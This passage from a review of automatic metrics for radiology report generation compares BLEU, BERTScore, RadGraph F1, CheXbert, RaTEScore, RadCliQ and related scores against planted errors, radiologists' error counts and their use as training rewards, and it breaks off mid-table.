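BLEU and ROUGE were almost bound to score the false reports above the reworded ones, since the instructions asked for high word overlap in the false reports and low overlap in the reworded ones. The result is more damaging for BERTScore, which was designed to recognise rewording. On CT-RATE, rewording lowered its score by 10.5 points, while false details lowered it by only 5.0. BERTScore's narrow range does not explain this, because stretching the scale would still leave the false reports with higher scores.

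The reworded reports also had a BERTScore only two points above that of reports generated by the CT-CHAT system, which scored 87.5. On Yuan and colleagues' own metric, which checks details, CT-CHAT scored 15.8. Reports with the right facts in unfamiliar words therefore got almost the same BERTScore as reports with most of the details wrong or missing.

The metrics built for radiology had mixed results. RadGraph F1, which compares clinical terms and the relations between them, also scored the false reports higher than the reworded ones. RaTEScore, which compares embeddings of medical terms, gave the two sets nearly the same scores. GREEN scored the reworded reports higher in both collections, but in the Merlin collection it gave these accurate rewrites of radiologists' reports only 17.6, compared with 30.2 for reports generated by a system that is also called Merlin.

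Yuan and colleagues' metric, CT-FineBench, gave much lower scores to reports with planted errors. A language model first writes questions from the reference report, such as "What is the diameter of the lung nodule in millimeters?" A language model then answers them from the candidate report and scores each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. A size within 10% of the reference scores 1, and one that is off by 10% to 30% scores 0.5.

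This test favours CT-FineBench, because the planted errors are in the very attributes its questions cover. CT-FineBench has no questions about findings that are absent from the reference, so a candidate that copied the reference and added an invented tumour would still get every answer right. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using a second metric as well. They also report no expert check of the edited reports, so the 25 points that CT-FineBench deducted from the reworded CT-RATE reports could reflect details lost in rewriting or errors in the metric.

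Two experts rated the accuracy of 100 system-generated reports from each collection, CT-RATE (chest) and Merlin (abdominal). BERTScore's Kendall's tau with the ratings was 0.26 on CT-RATE and 0.22 on Merlin. CT-FineBench correlated more strongly, at 0.38 and 0.31. BLEU-2 beat BERTScore on CT-RATE with 0.35 but reached only 0.09 on Merlin.

### Adding one error, then more

In *CTest-Metric*, Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026) tested eight metrics on CT-RATE with errors that Yuan and colleagues mostly left out. They had LLaMA 3.1 insert one, two or several errors into reference reports, mainly by swapping left and right and reversing negations. They then measured how far each metric's score fell from its score for the unaltered report.

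| Metric | One error | Two errors | Several errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | -0.08 | -0.13 | -0.61 |
| RadGraph F1 | -0.09 | -0.16 | -0.40 |

BERTScore fell the least of the eight metrics, by only about 0.02 even with several errors, partly because its scale is narrow. RadFM, the weakest system in Yuan and colleagues' test, averaged 0.81 on the same collection, so 0.02 is roughly a tenth of the distance between a perfect report and a very poor one. That is still a small penalty for a report with several wrong sides or reversed findings.

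Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody independently checked the edits. If LLaMA sometimes failed to insert an error, or changed something harmless, all of these drops are inaccurate. The comparison between metrics is more reliable than the figures, because every metric scored the same edited reports.

In a separate test, LLaMA rephrased the reports generated by seven systems. Scores on the four general metrics (BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore) fell by between 1% and 49%, depending on the metric and the system. Changes in RadGraph F1 ranged from a 42% fall to a 69% rise. GREEN was one of the two most stable metrics.

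For each system, Sharma and colleagues also took the 25 reports on which the metrics disagreed most, and asked clinical experts to rate all 175. Spearman's correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.70 for GREEN, 0.53 for RadGraph F1, and between 0.26 and 0.35 for the four general metrics. CRG, which compares lists of abnormalities, had a negative correlation.

Sharma and colleagues' figure of 0.70 for GREEN is hard to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' result. On 100 randomly chosen CT-RATE reports, Yuan and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of only 0.09 between GREEN and the experts. Their reports all came from one system, whereas Sharma and colleagues mixed seven systems and deliberately picked cases where the metrics diverged. Picking such cases brings out differences between metrics, so 0.70 is a poor guide to how GREEN would do on ordinary reports. BERTScore's correlation was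 similar in both studies, at 0.34 in Yuan and colleagues'.

### The same errors in six hospitals' styles

A hospital's writing habits can affect BERTScore more than errors do. In *ReXamine-Global*, Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues (2024) took 40 chest X-ray reports from each of six hospitals in different countries. The reports from Taiwan were full of abbreviations, those from Germany had been machine-translated, and those from the United States were longer than average. GPT-4 rewrote each report in the style of MIMIC-CXR, then planted a few errors in the rewrite to create a candidate. The team scored each candidate twice, once against the hospital's original report and once against the error-free rewrite. Two physicians counted the errors.

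| Country | Average errors | BERTScore against original | BERTScore against restyled version | Correlation with physicians, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 3.48 | 0.47 | 0.87 | -0.26 |
| Lebanon | 3.15 | 0.52 | 0.86 | -0.28 |
| Taiwan | 3.60 | 0.41 | 0.86 | -0.07 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2.38 | 0.43 | 0.87 | -0.25 |
| United States | 4.05 | 0.49 | 0.87 | -0.11 |
| Germany | 3.65 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.17 |

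(Positive correlations mean that BERTScore agreed with the physicians. The low scores against the originals suggest that the team used the rescaled version.)

Restyling the reference raised the average BERTScore by at least 0.34 in every country, although the candidates and their errors stayed the same. Comparing hospitals by BERTScore is also misleading. The Saudi candidates had the fewest errors but the second-lowest score against the originals, and the American candidates had the most errors but the second-highest score.

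Within each hospital, BERTScore mostly showed a slight tendency to rank worse reports above better ones. With 40 reports per hospital, chance can produce correlations of about 0.3 in either direction, so these figures are better evidence of no useful relation than of a reversed one. The correlations were still poor after the styles were matched, ranging from -0.33 to 0.07. A metric that used GPT-4 to count the lines needing correction did much better, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.60 against the originals and 0.52 to 0.78 against the restyled versions.

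The study assumes that restyling left the clinical content intact, but an expert checked only ten of the 240 restyled reports. Errors introduced by restyling would affect the comparison with the originals, though they are unlikely to explain a gap this large and this consistent across six hospitals.

### Planted errors and real ones

Planted errors let researchers test a metric on thousands of reports without having radiologists read them all. Because researchers know what each edit was meant to change, they can also tell what caused a change in score. If a metric scores a report that names the wrong lobe higher than an accurate rewording, it is not a reliable way to approve individual drafts.

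BERTScore may still rank systems correctly when they are far apart. On CT-RATE, Yuan and colleagues' three systems had BERTScores of 80.6, 84.2 and 87.5, and their scores on the questions about details followed the same order, at 4.4, 12.2 and 15.8. Real systems omit findings, invent others and choose different words in the same report, and a weak system tends to do badly on all three. The reports with planted errors scored 95.0, much closer to the reference than these systems' reports.

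The mix of errors also affects the result. Yuan and colleagues changed only details, and Sharma and colleagues mainly swapped left and right and changed negations. Banerjee and colleagues also let GPT-4 add and remove findings. None matched the mix to the errors that systems make, so a metric's average drop in these tests does not predict how much it would penalise a real system. A metric that ignores omissions could detect swapped sides and still give a high score to a system that leaves out half the findings.

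As systems improve, their real errors will probably look more like planted ones. A weak system's report differs from the reference almost everywhere, but a strong system may get everything right except the side of one effusion. BERTScore is least sensitive to this kind of mistake.

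## Metric scores against six radiologists' error counts

Tests with planted errors don't show how a metric handles errors that occur naturally. Most later work on this question relies on a study in which six radiologists counted the errors in 200 reports. Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023) released the counts in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, usually called ReXVal. The team described the study in a 2022 preprint and a revised 2023 article in the journal *Patterns*. The two give different figures for how well each metric agrees with the radiologists.

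### Fifty references, four candidates each

Yu and colleagues randomly picked 50 chest X-ray examinations from the test portion of MIMIC-CXR and used only the impression from each report as the reference. For each reference, they searched 185,538 other examinations in the archive and took the highest-scoring impression as the candidate, rather than having a system generate one from the images. They ran this search separately with four metrics. These were the general metrics BLEU-2 and BERTScore, and the radiology metrics RadGraph F1 and CheXbert similarity, which compares labels for common chest conditions.

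One reference described low lung volumes on both sides, crowded airways and vessels, and atelectasis (partial collapse) at both lung bases. The best match by BERTScore mentioned the low volumes and the atelectasis, while the best match by RadGraph F1 mentioned only the low volumes.

These candidates were close enough to their references for a radiologist to list each mistake, but they were also far closer than anything systems could write at the time. The best matches by BLEU averaged 0.566, while the best of five published systems reached 0.087. Yu and colleagues warn that the dataset may not represent reports that differ greatly from their references. The candidates came from the same hospital as the references, so they shared its writing habits.

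The six radiologists, all co-investigators in the study, saw each reference with its four candidates in random order and did not know how the team had chosen them. They counted errors in six categories:

- a finding that is not in the reference
- a missing finding
- a finding in the wrong location or position
- a finding with the wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference does not make
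- a missing comparison that describes a change since an earlier scan

For each of six categories, the radiologists counted clinically significant and insignificant errors separately, giving 12 counts per candidate and 14,400 in all. This error taxonomy has stayed in use longer than the metrics it was meant to test. GREEN and FineRadScore, two metrics based on language models, use the same six categories.

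### How well the metrics agreed

Yu and colleagues averaged the six radiologists' counts and compared them with the metric scores using Kendall's tau. In the table below, a positive value means higher scores went with fewer errors. The figures for the published version come from *FineRadScore* (Huang, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024), which reproduces them for comparison with its own metric.

| Metric | Preprint, all errors | Preprint, significant errors | Published version, 40 reports |
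|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.500 | 0.496 | 0.505 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.463 | 0.459 | 0.528 |
| BLEU | 0.459 | 0.445 | 0.414 |
| CheXbert similarity | 0.457 | 0.418 | 0.537 |

In the preprint, BLEU agreed with the radiologists about as well as the two clinical metrics did. In the published version, BLEU came last and CheXbert similarity moved from last to first. Neither order is reliable. With only 40 reports, the published version's 95% confidence intervals run from 0.16 to 0.64 for BLEU and from 0.33 to 0.72 for CheXbert similarity. The preprint gives much narrower intervals, such as 0.497 to 0.503 for BERTScore, but 50 examinations are too few for that precision.

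In *CRIMSON*, Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026) rescored the same reports and added ROUGE-L, which Yu and colleagues had not tested. They used only the significant errors and kept the four sets of 50 candidates separate.

| Metric | Best matches by BLEU | Best matches by BERTScore | Best matches by CheXbert | Best matches by RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
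| RadGraph F1 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| BERTScore | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| BLEU | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| RadCliQ-v1 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.12 |

ROUGE-L did at least as well as RadGraph F1 on three of the four sets, although it uses no medical knowledge and only measures how many words two texts share in the same order. This result probably depends on the candidates. When two impressions from one hospital are already similar, most of the remaining differences in wording are differences in fact, so a report with more errors shares fewer words with the reference.

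BLEU was much less consistent. It did worst on the reports that matched the reference best by RadGraph F1. Those reports already resemble the reference in their clinical terms, so differences in their BLEU scores may mostly reflect phrasing. The version of BLEU matters too. Yu and colleagues used BLEU-2, while *ReFINE* (2024) reports a tau of only 0.345 on ReXVal for BLEU-4.

### What the highest-scoring reports got wrong

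Because each candidate was the best match by one metric, the study also shows what a developer would get by maximizing that metric. In the preprint, the best matches by BLEU averaged 0.807 false findings each, compared with 0.477 for BERTScore and 0.427 for RadGraph F1. For clinically significant false findings, the averages were 0.607, 0.363 and 0.300, respectively.

BLEU and RadGraph F1 had almost the same tau in the preprint (0.459 and 0.463), but choosing reports by BLEU produced about twice as many significant false findings as choosing them by RadGraph F1. Tau measures how well a metric orders a given set of reports, most of which did not get its top score. Optimisation selects the top scorers, and these can contain the errors the metric penalises least even if it orders the other reports reasonably well.

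The best matches by CheXbert similarity averaged 0.227 location errors, twice the 0.113 for the best matches by BLEU. CheXbert labels record which conditions are present but not where, so a report that puts the right disease in the wrong lung can still match perfectly.

The preprint found no statistically significant differences between the four sets in the other categories. Its tests treated the six radiologists' counts for each report as separate data points. This gave 300 data points per metric from 50 reports and made the differences look more certain than they were.

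### How a moderate correlation can hide the worst error

A metric with a tau of 0.5 can still make many mistakes. If there are no ties, it puts one quarter of the pairs in the wrong order.

Even a very high tau can hide one disastrous score. Fifty reports form 1,225 pairs. Suppose that a metric orders 49 of them perfectly but gives the highest score to the report with the most errors. That report is in 49 pairs, and all of them are now discordant:

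tau = (1,176 - 49) / 1,225 = 0.92

This metric would look far better than any in the tables above, and it would still recommend the worst report in the set.

The error counts also ignore how dangerous each significant error is, because each one counts the same. Suppose one report misses a large pneumothorax, another gets the severity of two small effusions wrong, and a radiologist marks all three errors as significant. The first report then has one error and the second has two, so a metric that ranks the first report last agrees less with the counts, even though its ranking is clinically sensible. A metric could therefore agree perfectly with the counts without ranking the most dangerous report last.

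*RaTEScore* (2024), which reports a tau of 0.527 on ReXVal for its own metric, criticises raw counts for another reason. They treat one error in a single sentence the same as one error in twenty sentences. It instead divides the number of errors by the number that the report could have contained. This compares the accuracy of two systems more fairly, but it makes the safety problem worse. A false denial of a pneumothorax counts for less when the report also contains nineteen correct sentences, although the danger to the patient is the same.

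Baharoon and colleagues tested metrics on individual judgments with RadJudge, a set of 30 hard cases. In each case, three cardiothoracic radiologists agreed on how two or more candidate reports should rank, or that they were equally good. A metric passed a case if it ranked the reports in the same order, or if it scored equally good reports within 0.01 of each other.

| Metric | Cases passed, of 30 | Cases on location errors passed, of 3 |
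|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 2 | 0 |
| BLEU | 4 | 0 |
| BERTScore | 6 | 0 |
| RadCliQ-v1 | 8 | 0 |

ROUGE-L had the highest correlations of these four metrics on ReXVal and passed the fewest cases here. The test's design partly explains the low totals. Three cases depend on the patient's age or the reason for the scan, which none of these metrics uses, and a metric based on wording will rarely score two differently worded reports within 0.01 of each other. Baharoon and colleagues also wrote the cases to illustrate principles behind their own metric. ROUGE-L's two passes out of 30 therefore don't estimate how often it misjudges ordinary reports, but they do confirm that a metric can correlate well on 50 ordinary reports and still fail on difficult ones.

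### Drafts from real systems

The correlations were much weaker when Xu and colleagues applied ReXVal's categories to reports that three systems had generated from images. They added a category for unclear or ungrammatical writing and included findings sections as well as impressions. A good metric should have a negative tau here, because its scores should fall as errors increase. Across all 624 candidates, tau was -0.04 for ROUGE, -0.03 for BERTScore and -0.01 for RadGraph F1, and none of these was distinguishable from zero. CheXbert had a tau of 0.07, so it gave slightly higher scores to reports with more significant errors.

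As with BLEU, comparing only candidates for the same reference improved BERTScore's tau, to -0.16. Xu and colleagues then broke this comparison down by type of significant error. CheXbert did well on missing findings, with a tau of -0.50. For false findings, wrong locations and wrong severities, even the best metric they tested had no correlation with the radiologists' counts distinguishable from zero. Some of these tests were small. Only about 80 references had candidates that differed in their number of location errors, so the test could have missed a weak correlation, though probably not a strong one.

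The hospital's writing style also makes a difference. In the six-hospital test by Banerjee and colleagues, where a positive correlation is good, BLEU-2 tended to give higher scores to reports with more errors at every hospital, with correlations from -0.20 to -0.48 against the original references. After the team rewrote the references in the candidates' style, the correlations were still negative, from -0.06 to -0.34. Those candidates contained planted errors, unlike ReXVal's, so style is not the only difference between the two studies. Still, the tau of about 0.45 in the preprint is not a fixed property of BLEU.

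### RadCliQ

Yu and colleagues noticed that the metrics failed in different ways and tried combining them. They called the result RadCliQ, short for Radiology Report Clinical Quality. It is a linear regression, a weighted sum with weights chosen to come as close as possible to the radiologists' counts. The preprint's version uses two metrics to predict the total number of errors:

predicted errors = 1.642 - 0.559 × BLEU - 0.526 × RadGraph F1

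Both scores enter the formula as the number of standard deviations above or below average. The formula predicts 1.64 errors for a report with average scores and 0.56 for one that is a standard deviation above average on both. For a report one standard deviation above average on BLEU and one below on RadGraph F1, it predicts 1.61 errors, about the same as for an average report, so wording that matches the reference can offset clinical facts that don't.

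BERTScore had the highest tau of the four metrics in the preprint, but Yu and colleagues left it out of this first formula. They had also scored five published systems and a baseline that assigned each patient a random report from the archive. All five systems scored higher than the random reports on BLEU and RadGraph F1, but not all five did on BERTScore or CheXbert similarity.

In the preprint, RadCliQ has a tau of 0.522 for total errors. Yu and colleagues fitted the formula to the same 200 reports they tested it on, so this figure is likely somewhat too high. The inflation is probably small, because a regression with three fitted parameters can't easily overfit 200 reports. But RadCliQ's lead over BERTScore was only 0.022, which even a small inflation could explain.

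A bigger concern is that the regression was fitted only to close matches. It predicted that the best of the five published systems would make 5.5% fewer errors than the random reports. The systems may really have been that poor, but their scores were also far below most of the scores used to fit the regression, and a straight line fitted to good reports may not hold for bad ones.

The published version is more convincing. According to Huang and colleagues, it combines all four metrics and keeps 40 of the 200 reports for testing. On those 40, RadCliQ's tau was 0.615, compared with 0.537 for CheXbert similarity, the best single metric. Their confidence intervals overlap widely, at 0.45 to 0.75 for RadCliQ and 0.33 to 0.72 for CheXbert similarity.

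The RadCliQ formula has changed more than once. The team's code release, *rajpurkarlab/CXR-Report-Metric* (2023), switched to RadCliQ-v1 in May 2023, and Banerjee and colleagues tested both that version and the older RadCliQ-v0. A result labelled only "RadCliQ" could come from any of several formulas.

### RadCliQ on the ReXrank leaderboard

RadCliQ-v1 became influential through the ReXrank leaderboard. *ReXrank* (2024) compared 16 models on eight metrics and ranked them by RadCliQ-v1 by default. Lower RadCliQ values are better because the metric predicts errors, so the leaderboard shows 1/RadCliQ-v1 to make higher scores better.

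Taking the reciprocal keeps systems in the same order as long as all the values are positive, but it exaggerates differences between the best ones. Lowering RadCliQ from 1.0 to 0.9 adds 0.11 to the displayed score, while lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5 adds 0.33. The reciprocal would also misrank near-perfect reports if their values were negative, which a regression can produce even though a report can't have fewer than zero errors. In Huang and colleagues' tests, drafts that a language model had corrected to match the reference averaged about -1.2 on RadCliQ. If RadCliQ-v1 behaves in the same way, a system that good would rank last.

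In *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved*, Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2025) describe a ReXrank competition that closed in March 2025. They ranked 24 models by FineRadScore, in which a language model lists the corrections a report needs and rates how serious each one is, and still reported 1/RadCliQ-v1 alongside it. On the IU X-ray collection, the model that came first by FineRadScore was 18th by RadCliQ-v1, and the model that came first by RadCliQ-v1 was eighth by FineRadScore. FineRadScore is also an automatic metric, so this disagreement alone doesn't establish which ranking is better.

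The organisers broke down the results of 24 models on 10,000 examinations from 67 American sites. MoERad-IU had the highest overall 1/RadCliQ-v1, at 1.018, but it scored 2.061 on normal examinations and only 0.755 on abnormal ones. MedVersa was just behind overall, at 1.008, and had the highest score on abnormal examinations, 0.856. Zhang and colleagues found that 43% of MedVersa's reports on abnormal examinations were free of significant errors, compared with 38% of MoERad-IU's. The top-ranked model was therefore especially good at matching reports on healthy patients, the same advantage that lets a template for a normal report score well on BLEU.

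RadCliQ-v1 also correlates strongly with the metrics it contains. Zhang and colleagues found that 1/RadCliQ-v1 had a correlation of 0.90 with BERTScore and 0.84 with RadGraph F1 on IU X-ray. A developer who reports all three therefore has much less independent evidence than three unrelated metrics would provide.

RadCliQ-v1's agreement with radiologists varies widely between studies. *ReFINE* reports a tau of 0.631 on ReXVal, in line with the published article. *CRIMSON*, by Baharoon and colleagues, reports between 0.12 and 0.35 on the same reports, the lowest of the five metrics in the table above on all four sets. They computed it with RadEval, software by Xu and colleagues, who warn that composite scores such as RadCliQ are hard to replicate. Pranav Rajpurkar, who leads the group behind RadCliQ, is also the last author of *CRIMSON*, so the low figures don't come from a rival group, though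 the paper does promote a newer metric. Until someone reconciles the two results, a developer who wants to use RadCliQ-v1 should first check that their code reproduces the published agreement on ReXVal.

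## RadGraph F1 and the comparison of extracted facts

RadGraph F1, one of the scores inside RadCliQ, compares facts instead of wording. A program finds the body parts and observations in each report and labels each observation as present, uncertain or absent. The score measures how many labelled items the two reports share. Deleting "no" changes a label, so this kind of metric can detect an error that barely changes BLEU or BERTScore.

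### How RadGraph labels a report

*RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) introduced the dataset and program that the metric relies on. It calls each labelled word or short phrase an entity and uses four types: anatomy, observation definitely present, observation uncertain, and observation definitely absent. Observations include diseases and general words such as "increased".

Relations link the entities. "Located at" links an observation to a body part, and "modify" links a word to the one it qualifies, such as "small" to "effusion". "Suggestive of" links an observation to a conclusion drawn from it, such as "opacity" to "infection".

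Radiologists annotated 500 MIMIC-CXR reports in this way, one radiologist per report, and marked 14,579 entities and 10,889 relations. Jain and colleagues trained a language model on these annotations and tested it on 100 other reports, half from MIMIC-CXR and half from Stanford's CheXpert archive. Two radiologists had independently annotated each test report, so the team could compare the model's accuracy with the radiologists' agreement with each other. The figures below are F1 scores.

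| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Entities, program | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Entities, two radiologists | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Relations, program | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Relations, two radiologists | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The program is good at recognising absent observations (0.95 and 0.91) and much worse with uncertain ones (0.70 and 0.71). Its mistakes cancel out if it mislabels the same phrase in both reports, but if it mislabels the phrase in only one, the score falls as though the candidate had a clinical error.

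Relations are less reliable partly because there is often more than one sensible way to draw them. For "bands of coarse linear opacity", one radiologist linked the first three descriptive words directly to "opacity", and the other linked them in a chain. A metric that compares relations could penalise a difference like this even though both radiologists understood the phrase the same way.

### From labels to a score

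Jain and colleagues used F1 only to test their program. Other researchers turned it into a metric for whole reports, in several versions. Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, defined three. Each reduces a report to a set of items and computes:

precision = shared items / items in the candidate

recall = shared items / items in the reference

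F1 combines the two as in ROUGE-L.

In the simplest version, an item is an entity with its label. The second version also records whether the entity has a relation pointing to another entity, and the third records the type and target of that relation. Xu and colleagues describe an older version that scores entities and relations separately and averages the two scores.

In the sentence "the heart is normal in size and there is no pneumothorax", the rules give four entities. "Heart" and "size" are anatomy, "normal" is a present observation, and "pneumothorax" is an absent observation. One relation goes from "size" to "heart" and another from "normal" to "heart". Removing "no" changes "pneumothorax" from absent to present. The other three entities still match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 3/4.

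The table compares this false candidate with two correct ones. One only replaces "normal" with "unremarkable", and the other is the earlier rewording, "cardiac silhouette within normal limits without pneumothorax". (These are hand calculations, and the real program might label some words differently.)

| Version of RadGraph F1 | "No" deleted | "Unremarkable" for "normal" | Full rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
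| Entities and labels | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Also whether a relation exists | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Also the exact relation | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Average of entities and relations | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

RadGraph F1 penalizes the false pneumothorax, but the first three versions penalize a harmless synonym just as much. The fourth penalizes the synonym more, because it also breaks a relation. All four versions score the false sentence above the full rewording.

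RadGraph F1 is clinically informed, but it does not weight errors by severity. A false pneumothorax lowers the score as much as any other mismatched entity. The annotated reports average 29 entities, so reversing one label in a report of that length would lower the simplest version of the score only from 1 to 0.97.

The simpler versions can also miss a mistake. Suppose the reference is "right effusion and left pneumothorax" and the candidate is "left effusion and right pneumothorax". The entities and labels are identical, so the first two versions give a perfect 1, even though a doctor relying on the candidate might put a chest drain in the wrong side. The other two versions compare the relations and give 0.5.

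Published RadGraph F1 scores are comparable only if they use the same version of the metric. Xu and colleagues scored findings written by the system CheXagent for MIMIC-CXR and got 26.8, 24.2 or 17.4 out of 100, depending on which of Delbrouck and colleagues' versions they used.

### Synonyms, short reports and other scans

Exact matching is a serious problem when hospitals describe the same finding differently. *HeadCT-ONE* (Acosta, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two head CT reports with identical findings where RadGraph matched only a quarter of the entities.

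Short reports can score even lower. For a healthy patient, "no acute cardiopulmonary abnormality" may be an adequate conclusion, but it shares no entities with the sentence about the heart and the pneumothorax. Its RadGraph F1 would be zero, compared with 0.75 for the sentence that falsely reports a pneumothorax.

Acosta and colleagues measured RadGraph F1 on normal head CT reports from 20 sites. Pairs of normal reports from different sites averaged only 0.33, and pairs of one normal and one abnormal report averaged 0.17. Differences in writing style probably explain much of the low score for the normal pairs, but RadGraph's training is another possible cause. Its annotated reports were all about chest X-rays, so they contained little of the vocabulary of brain scans.

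Among later versions of RadGraph, *RadGraph2* (2023) adds information about how a disease changes between scans, and RadGraph-XL adds CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis, and MRI scans of the brain. RadGraph-XL has more than 2,300 annotated reports, according to *HARE* (2025), which extends the same approach to reports on tissue samples. A broader vocabulary helps a program find the right entities, but synonyms such as "normal" and "unremarkable" still do not match.

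### CheXbert's 14 labels

CheXbert is a language model that classifies the same 14 observations as the rule-based CheXpert labeler, marking each as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. These labels leave out most of a report's detail, which avoids many problems with synonyms. For example, "cardiomegaly" and "enlarged cardiac silhouette" should get the same label. The usual score, CheXbert F1, compares the labels of the candidate and the reference. CheXbert similarity, which Yu and colleagues tested, compares the model's numerical representations of the two reports.

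With all 14 labels, deleting "no" from the example should change the positive label from "no finding" to "pneumothorax". The two reports then share no positive label, so an F1 for that report alone would be 0. But many papers use only five labels (atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion). These don't include pneumothorax, so the false report and the correct one get the same labels. The choice of labels also affects ordinary results. Delbrouck and colleagues' best system scored 62.2 with five labels and 56.0 with all 14.

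Labels leave out side, size, and any disease that is not on the list. If the score counts only positive labels, omitting "no pneumothorax" does not lower it, even when the doctor ordered the scan to check for one.

These gaps may explain CheXbert's mixed results in Xu and colleagues' comparison with radiologists. SRR-BERT, a newer model with 55 labels, had a tau of -0.13 in the same test. That correlation is weak but in the right direction, unlike CheXbert's. The models also differ in other ways, so the longer list of labels may not be the only reason for the better result.

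### RaTEScore's weighted entities

RaTEScore keeps the individual entities but compares them by meaning. It sorts them into five types: anatomy, abnormality, disease, non-abnormality, and non-disease. "Pleural effusion" is an abnormality in "small pleural effusion" and a non-abnormality in "no evidence of pleural effusion".

RaTEScore turns each entity's name into an embedding and matches it to the most similar entity in the other report. If the types differ, a penalty lowers the similarity. The metric then averages the similarities, weighting some pairs of types more than others. It does this in both directions and combines the results as in F1. Its developers chose the weights and the penalty to fit a set of human ratings.

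A contradiction can still earn partial credit. When "no" is dropped, the two pneumothorax entities have the same name but different types. If the penalty halved their similarity and the sentence had four equally weighted entities, the score would be 0.88, higher than the 0.75 from RadGraph F1's simplest version. The real weights and penalty would give a different figure. The weights also depend on entity type, so a large pneumothorax can't count for more than a harmless scar if both are abnormalities.

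The developers trained RaTEScore's entity recognizer on text covering nine kinds of imaging, which should make it less dependent on chest X-ray vocabulary. RaTEScore's correlation with radiologists' ratings of single sentences was 0.54, higher than for the older metrics they tested. But RaTEScore does not link entities as RadGraph does, so it has no direct way to check which side a finding is on. It also has no separate entity type for descriptions such as size. These limitations fit the earlier CT results, in which reports with false details scored almost the same as accurate rewordings.

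### Matching concepts instead of words

Acosta and colleagues' metric, HeadCT-ONE, maps entities to an ontology, a structured list of standard concepts, to handle synonyms. It treats descriptions such as "acute" or "small" as a separate entity type. The final score is the average of an F1 for entities and an F1 for relations, and the user can give more weight to selected types or to a single finding.

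To test it, the team had GPT-4o reword 400 head CT reports and produce versions with errors. A useful metric should score the reworded reports much higher than the ones with errors.

| Metric | Reworded | With errors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| RaTEScore | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| HeadCT-ONE without the ontology | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
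| HeadCT-ONE | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| HeadCT-ONE, only observations that are present | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

The ontology doubled the score for reworded reports, but the gap remained slightly smaller than RadGraph F1's. Most of the improvement came from counting only observations that are present, which produced a gap of 0.20 even without the ontology. This did not help RadGraph F1, perhaps because RadGraph also classes many descriptive words as observations.

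Counting only what is present also solves the problem of normal reports written in different styles. If neither report contains an abnormality, there is nothing to compare, and HeadCT-ONE gives a perfect score. This worked for 19 of the 20 sites. At the other site, the program wrongly counted "aeration", from a sentence about normal sinuses, as an observation. With so few items to compare, one extraction error can determine the whole score.

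The setting also has a clinical drawback, because a report that doesn't say whether there is a haemorrhage loses no points if the correct answer was "no". Users can give haemorrhage extra weight. In one example, this lowered the score for two otherwise similar reports from 0.82 to 0 because only one mentioned bleeding. However, someone still has to decide which findings deserve extra weight.

### RadGraph as a training reward

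Developers also use these metrics to train report-generation systems. In reinforcement learning, a system drafts reports, a metric scores them, and training makes high-scoring drafts more likely. Delbrouck and colleagues trained a system this way with RadGraph F1 on MIMIC-CXR. When the reward included their second version of the metric, that score rose from 20.2 to 34.7 out of 100. CheXbert F1 rose from 44.8 to 62.2, while BLEU-4 rose only from 10.5 to 11.4. Two radiologists compared up to 100 pairs of reports and on average preferred the new system to an earlier one trained with a different factual reward.

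The strictest version of RadGraph F1, which gives no credit for a partly correct relation, worked less well as a reward on most measures. Delbrouck and colleagues suggest that it was too demanding, since only about 20% of the system's relations matched the reference exactly.

After training, the system recovered none of the observations that the references marked as uncertain, and 30% of them appeared in its reports as definitely present or absent. It had recovered only 3% before this training, so the reward did not create the problem. But uncertain observations make up less than 5% of entities, and a score that counts every entity equally gives little reward for getting them right.

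In one of the paper's examples of improvement, the trained system's report described a small right pleural effusion and then stated that there was no pleural effusion. The reference described effusions on both sides. RadGraph F1 rose from 0 to 22.2 because other entities matched and the metric does not check whether a report contradicts itself.

Delbrouck and colleagues warned that a system rewarded only for entities could produce ungrammatical lists of medical words. They therefore gave BERTScore the same weight as RadGraph F1 in the reward, and added a small term for predicting the reference text. Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026) give an example of this problem in *REVA-PO*. A candidate that begins "lungs lungs clear clear" and continues that way had a RadGraph F1 of 0.75, while a normal, readable report had 0.50. BLEU ranked them correctly, with 0.03 for the repetitive text and 0.17 for the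 readable report.

Rewarding RadGraph F1 alone can also make reports too short. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) trained the same system with four different rewards. One was GLEU, which, like BLEU, counts matching word sequences. All scores below are out of 100.

| Reward | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 | GREEN | Average length in characters |
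|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 | 49.0 | 29.1 | 207 |
| RadGraph F1 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 23.5 | 93 |
| RadCliQ | 25.8 | 57.0 | 32.7 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 23.9 | 56.5 | 33.1 | 206 |
| GLEU | 25.3 | 56.0 | 33.7 | 209 |

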